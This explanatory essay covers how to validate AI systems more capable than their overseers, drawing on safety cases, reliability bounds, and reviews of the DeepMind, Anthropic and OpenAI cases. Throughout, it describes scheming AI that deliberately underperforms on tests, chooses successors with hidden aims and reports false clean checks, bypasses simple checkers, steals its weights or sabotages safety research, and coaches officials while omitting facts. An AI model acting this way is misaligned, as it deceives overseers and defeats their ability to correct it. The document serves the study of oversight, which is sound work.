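Some philosophers argue that if an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict, because mixing in your own opinion will make you wrong more often. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects this for AI systems. An adviser may have overlooked something the user knows, and its general success makes the user less likely to notice the oversight.

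Lange would treat the adviser's verdict as one reason among others. People should withhold or reconsider their deference when the question lies outside the field where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows signs of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

These conditions work well for a doctor using a system that reads X-rays, because other doctors can check the system's record. They are much more restrictive for a system smarter than its validators. Nobody has shown that an adviser is reliable on questions that nobody can settle, so Lange's condition about the system's field would usually rule out deferring to the system on those questions.

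#### Handing over at about human level

People may come to defer to AI systems without deciding to. If AI agents complete a thousand weeks' worth of research every day, human reviewers can read only a small part of it, and their approval becomes a formality. Supporters of a planned handover argue that it should be compared with this weak oversight, not with people carefully checking everything.

Developers would first try to replace human researchers with AI researchers of about the same ability, because people can test these much as they would assess a colleague. The developers would have to show that the AI researchers do the work at least as well as the people they replace, and that they will keep behaving as they did in the tests. Ordinary tests can establish much about their skill, but showing that their good behavior will last also requires evidence against scheming. The new researchers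 would then build and test slightly more capable successors, so that no system has to judge one far more capable than itself. Clymer and colleagues described a similar process in their report on safety cases.

Redwood Research recommends deferring to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to take over safety research and strategy. It expects weaker systems to be less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and restrict, and less harmful if stolen. It suggests aiming for systems with the judgement of top human experts, which they would have to maintain through the equivalent of decades of work.

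Redwood Research argues that a more capable system would save little time on the safety work. Even a system at about human level would work many times faster than people, who would need far longer to prepare the handover than the system would need to do the work. Suppose the preparation takes six months and the AI system then has to do two years' worth of human work. That work takes about five weeks at 20 times human speed and a day and a half at 500 times. The more capable system shortens the whole process from a little over seven months to six, which seems too small a gain to justify the extra risk. The weaker system can also investigate whether handing over to a stronger one would be wise.

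Redwood Research says that a rushed handover to AI systems would pose huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. It recommends such a handover for situations where developers can't get that time.

#### Trust along a chain

Critics object that if people judge the first AI system, which judges the second, and so on, nobody can inspect the resulting chain of trust. By the tenth system, no person can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and the main reason to trust that system is the ninth system's verdict. If people rewarded the first system for arguments that merely persuaded them, it may have learned to be persuasive instead of right, and it could pass this on to later systems. Even if each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten go well is only about 60%.

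Supporters reply that errors don't have to accumulate in this way. A careful and honest system would look for faults in its successor and correct them, including any it had passed on. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference". It is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, it thinks the systems would probably have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks. But this is a judgement about systems nobody has built, and it assumes developers have dealt with scheming separately.

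The possibility of self-correction is a good answer to worries about small, honest mistakes. It doesn't help if the first system is scheming, because that system could choose a successor with the same hidden aims and report that all the checks had gone well. It also doesn't help if an honest system has a blind spot that its successors inherit. People therefore have to catch these problems before the first handover, because afterward the flawed system would be running the checks. Before the handover, they can still test the system on work they understand and limit what it can do.

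## Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single kind of evidence is enough to justify deploying a system smarter than its validators, so developers have to combine several kinds in one safety case. How much confidence the case justifies depends on whether every piece of evidence has to be sound or only one piece does, and on which doubts apply to more than one piece.

### Steps that must all hold

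Suppose a safety case has ten steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and the validators are 95% confident in each. If the doubts about the steps are independent, their confidence in the conclusion should be

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

Validators who checked each step separately might be satisfied with every one and still be wrong about the conclusion 40% of the time. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they would need about 99.5% confidence in each step.

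The doubts may also be related. If all ten steps would fail for one reason, such as the system recognising every test, confidence in the conclusion is 95%, the same as for a single step. If no two steps would ever fail together, it is only 50%. Validators who don't know how the doubts overlap can therefore claim no more than 50% confidence. Leaving steps out of the argument would not make the case stronger, because the developer would still depend on them and reviewers could no longer question them.

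### Separate lines of argument

A developer can also give two or more separate arguments, which engineers call legs, for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, liken this to the saying that two heads are better than one. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, start from an analogy with redundant software, in which two versions of a program should be more reliable together than either is alone. Two legs might likewise give more confidence than one, but they can also fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

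Suppose one leg is a long series of tests and the other is a formal proof, either of which would establish the claim if its assumptions were true. Each leg has a 5% chance of depending on a false assumption. If these chances are independent, the chance that both legs fail is 0.25%. But the testers judged the outputs against a specification, and the proof shows only that the program meets the same specification. If there is a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, and this is part of the 5% for each leg, the chance that both fail is about 2.1%. Adding a third leg that uses the specification lowers the chance that all the legs fail only to about 2.0%. The developer would do better to spend the effort checking the specification.

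A clean test record, a clean record in use and an AI adviser's approval can all depend on the assumption that the system is not scheming. A scheming system could produce both clean records, and an adviser built on the same model might share its aims. Before treating pieces of evidence as independent, validators should write down what each one assumes and look for assumptions that appear more than once.

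### A complex channel beside a simple one

Nuclear plants often protect a complicated control system with a much simpler device that can shut the reactor down. An accident then requires both to fail on the same demand. Engineers can't multiply the two failure rates, because both systems tend to fail on the same difficult demands.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around this. They treat the complicated channel, A, as something that certainly contains faults and has some failure rate. The other channel, B, is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Whether B is perfect depends on its design, which stays the same from one demand to the next, so a difficult demand can't change it. If B is perfect, the two channels never fail together. If it isn't,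 the calculation assumes the worst, that B fails every time A does. This gives

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

Suppose A fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million. By the 3/p bound, the engineers would need about three million clean demands to show this by testing the whole system, but only about 30,000 to establish the figure for A. Over a million demands, the chance of any accident is at most 1%, because there is a 99% chance that B never fails.

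The multiplication can still give too low a bound if the engineers' doubts about the two channels are connected. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have misunderstood what temperature the reactor can withstand, and that this would make both channels useless. That shared misunderstanding raises the bound from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000.

For an AI system, A would be the capable model and B a simple program that checks or limits what the model does. The result holds up well even if the model is scheming and searches for situations in which B fails, because the bound already covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This requires that the model cannot alter or bypass B. Validators also have no good estimate of how often a scheming model would try to cause harm, so they may have to assume that it always would. The bound then equals the probability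 that B is imperfect, and all the assurance comes from B.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that the bound applies only in special cases where B is simple enough to be possibly perfect. B must also have a safe state to put the system into. A reactor can shut down and a payment system can refuse a transfer, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. And a simple program must be able to recognise the danger. Engineers could write a short program that blocks payments above $1,000 or to accounts missing from an approved list, and verify every line of it, but they couldn't write one to decide whether a research plan is dangerous. A checker able to judge the plan would have to understand it about as well as the system that wrote it, and would then be far too complicated for anyone to believe it perfect.

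### The search for defeaters

Validators can seldom defend the exact percentages that these calculations need. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method, assessors therefore decide whether an argument is sound before they estimate how much confidence it deserves. The goal is "indefeasible confidence", which means no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

Assessors look at the case in three ways. In the positive view, they check that the evidence supports the lowest-level claims and that each group of claims is enough to establish the claim above it. In the negative view, they look for defeaters and require an answer to each. They then consider the residual doubts, which nobody could remove, and decide whether they are small enough to accept. If they start with the residual doubts, they may assign a probability to an argument that doesn't work.

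Developers can support a step with a *theory*, a general explanation of why and when a method works. The 3/p bound could be one, but a developer who relies on it has to show that its three assumptions hold for the tests used. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, which may reveal problems they would miss by reading the developer's argument from top to bottom.

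Looking for defeaters, or objections that would undermine the safety case, is much better than adding up favourable results. But the search stops when the assessors run out of ideas. If the system is smarter than they are, their confidence may seem indefeasible only because none of them could think of the objection that matters.

The search can also fail because nobody really wants to find anything. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, and Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) concluded that preparing it had been a chance to find the design flaws behind the fire. The review found that the work became a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of flying.

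Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, blames confirmation bias for failures like this, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She recommends that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

### DeepMind's scheming-inability case

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. They argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled people, and situational awareness, an understanding of its own position and surroundings. According to tests on simpler stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

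Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for publishing the case and making its argument unusually explicit, but they found serious gaps.

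DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers first looked for examples of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting DeepMind's assumption.

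Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's was well above it. Both incidents show that a single change can cause enormous damage before anyone reacts. A saboteur who can make such a change needs to hide it only until it takes effect. But both incidents were accidents, so they don't prove that someone could have done the same thing deliberately and escaped detection.

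The reviewers then asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked these abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it lacked the abilities it would need in real use. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

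DeepMind's argument resembles the two-legged arguments above, because it succeeds if the model lacks either ability. Suppose validators are 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness. If those doubts are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 99%. But if half of the doubt about each ability comes from a 5% chance that the model underperformed on both sets of tests, that figure drops to about 95%. If there is also a 10% chance that a model could cause severe harm without having both abilities, the case supports only about 85% confidence.

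Much of what the reviewers wanted was more basic. The published case doesn't define severe harm, specify whether "the model" includes the tools around it, or explain how far "internal deployment" extends in a company with about 185,000 employees. It also doesn't specify which future observations would invalidate it, even though it relies on the model lacking abilities that DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve. The reviewers also argue that testing the finished product isn't enough for such a high-stakes decision, and that a developer needs evidence about its organisation and how it built the system.

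DeepMind may have had some of the missing documents and not published them, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. The review therefore doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, but it does give good reason not to deploy a model based on the published case.

### Anthropic's nine pathways

Anthropic also began by planning a safety case with three separate arguments, which Bowman (2025) describes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the company's report on Claude Opus 4. The company hoped to show that the model couldn't carry out catastrophic sabotage (capability), that it didn't intend to (alignment), and that people would notice and stop any attempt (control). If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would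 be one in a thousand.

None of the three arguments was strong enough. An unmonitored model could already do a good deal of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models have no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that something unusual in a task would occasionally push a model out of its normal character and give it a chance to do damage. No leading company had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling control argument, partly because of privacy and the time people take to respond to an alert.

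Anthropic instead listed nine representative pathways to catastrophe, such as the model sabotaging safety research, stealing its own weights or interfering with government decisions. It collected a few dozen smaller claims about the model and the company's safeguards. For each pathway, it wrote a couple of pages explaining how the relevant claims combined to make the risk low. In the 60-page report, Anthropic concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low. METR and an internal team with access to the same information reviewed the report. Both disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

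This allowed Anthropic to use evidence that was good enough for some dangers but too weak to cover all of them. But all nine arguments have to work. If each leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total could be as high as 9%. The list of pathways also has to be complete enough that ruling out all nine rules out sabotage in general. Bowman says that the team kept revising the list until they felt reasonably confident of this. Their confidence is easier to accept for Claude Opus 4 than for a system that could think of a pathway the team hadn't considered.

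Most of the later work was finding out who inside the company would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. This meant talking to hundreds of people. The team discovered that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the pathways. As with the shared specification, one overlooked setting could have weakened several arguments that appeared to be separate. Bowman adds that the team learned much more from a real deployment than from the detailed cases they had written for imaginary future models.

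The report took about six months to write and came out several months after the model, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. Bowman expects later reports to take less time. Anthropic has committed to writing one for every model that advances the frontier. METR reviewed the report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Anthropic calls these documents risk reports because Bowman thinks "safety case" implies a rigour, backed by decades of failure statistics, that AI developers don't yet have.

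### OpenAI's dissents and vetoes

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover safety cases for training frontier models. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines call for evidence about how training shapes a model's behaviour and how well the company contains and monitors the model.

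OpenAI's training safety guidelines also require someone other than the case's author to write a dissent, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter must look for flaws in the argument and estimate the risk independently, and the team running the training must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must begin a plan to pause every affected run.

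The written dissent is a sensible way to apply Leveson's advice, and giving each leader a veto makes approval harder. But the leaders all read the same case and the same dissent, so if both documents omit a serious flaw, several vetoes may be little better than one.

A dissent is also useful only if its author feels free to write what they think. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals, and the way the company communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is the account of the people who lost their jobs, but a company that relies on internal dissent has good reason to find out whether its employees feel that way.

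### Outside assessors

People outside the company have less to lose by objecting. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce would work inside the company.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the announcement:

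1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

These are good claims to test because together they come close to an argument that a model isn't scheming. But they are not independent. If the claim about detection is false, finding no attempts during tests and internal use is much weaker evidence that there weren't any.

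METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

The terms of Transluce's six-week pilot show how much an outside assessor still depends on the developer. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read safety case documents, some private tests and the unedited reasoning of several models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They accept no payment from OpenAI. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't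 publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

The restriction on internal models matters most for systems smarter than their validators, because a company may keep its most capable models internal for months before releasing them, if it releases them at all. During that time, the public has to rely on the committee to act on what it reads.

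Sam Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx says employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

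Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary programme but says that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both points seem fair. Anthropic's experience suggests that the missing access matters, because its team found important weaknesses by asking hundreds of people what would happen in practice. Assessors who saw mainly test results and documents would probably have missed the file permissions.

### Distance from established practice

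Some safety engineers think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases usually begin once a system is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, a system's safety comes from decisions engineers make throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and testing is one part of that work. A safety case written only at the end can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

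Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin by listing hazards, then remove each one if they can, reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't, and record who has accepted the remaining risk. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make dangerous weapons because its training data includes the relevant science. The developer can't filter out all of that science, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and has someone take responsibility for the remaining risk. The safety case records these decisions from the start of development until the system is retired.

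Evidence about how a system was developed would give validators something to check that doesn't depend on how the system behaves in a test. They can check what data a company used, or whether it fixed a known fault, even if they can't follow the system's work. That advantage shrinks as developers use AI to select the data and write the training code, because validators then need to trust those AI systems too.

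Established practice also has limits. Feakins and colleagues point out that in an ordinary risk assessment, even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem infinitely serious. To ease this problem, they suggest using a principle from British regulation: a company should reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop when further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. However, the company needs an estimate of the risk to make that comparison, and this is hard to get for an unprecedented system. Engineers also need to identify each hazard before they can record a decision about it.

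Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a different objection, which is that writing safety cases harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long made the same complaint about badly written cases, and that a proper one is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers the worry about biased thinking well, but it doesn't address Greenblatt's estimate that even favourable evidence would leave about a 3% chance that a model is scheming.

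Suppose that estimate is right, and that validators are also 99% confident in a containment system that would hold even against a scheming model. If those doubts are independent, the chance that the model is scheming and the containment is faulty is

0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,300. That is much better than 3%, but it is still 3,000 times the limit of one in ten million a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Not every such failure would end in catastrophe, so the real risk would be lower. But validators would need strong evidence about how much lower, and they have no record of similar systems to supply it. Better organisation of the same evidence won't close a gap of that size.

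### Understanding a case that AI has written

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could not have written it otherwise. An AI model can now produce a fluent and consistent case that no person has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that decision-makers show they understand the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision itself, and why they chose it over the alternatives.

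For each of these, decision-makers would have to trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict how the case would change if part of it did, challenge it, and say how they would revise it. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests for this, including defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical error.

Nobody understands every part of a large safety case, so decision-makers may defer to specialists, but they have to say where they do so and why it is justified. They also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. If an official needs only the result of a test, not knowing how the test works internally is harmless. If the official doesn't fully understand an assumption that the whole case depends on, they must resolve this, justify relying on someone else or decline to decide. Barrett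 and colleagues also treat unease as a reason to search further, since a case can look consistent only because it leaves out awkward facts.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. The exercise changed the decision and the system as well as the safety argument, which suggests that the questions are useful. But they have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests measure understanding.

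An official can pass all these tests and still approve a dangerous system if the safety case is false. An AI author could coach the official to repeat the argument, defend it and answer common objections, while leaving out a fact that would have changed the official's mind. One protection is to test officials' understanding of the system as well as the document, by having them predict how the system will behave in a new situation and checking whether they were right. This works only for behaviour that people can safely observe and judge, and a scheming system might choose to confirm their predictions.

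Deferring to the author also becomes harder to justify when the author is an AI, because an official who does so needs a separate argument that the AI is competent and honest. If that AI is the system under review, or a closely related one, the argument comes close to assuming what the safety case is meant to establish.

Validators can still use an AI-written case if they treat it as a list of claims to check. A proof checker can confirm some, company records can confirm others, and people can repeat some of the experiments. Validators would have to take the rest on trust, and if the system is much smarter than they are, that may include the steps on which everything else depends. Barrett and colleagues note that being unable to understand a highly advanced AI system may itself be useful to know. By their rules, the decision-maker should not approve the system if the decision depends on something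 that nobody understands and nobody can justify taking on trust, even if the rest of the case appears complete.
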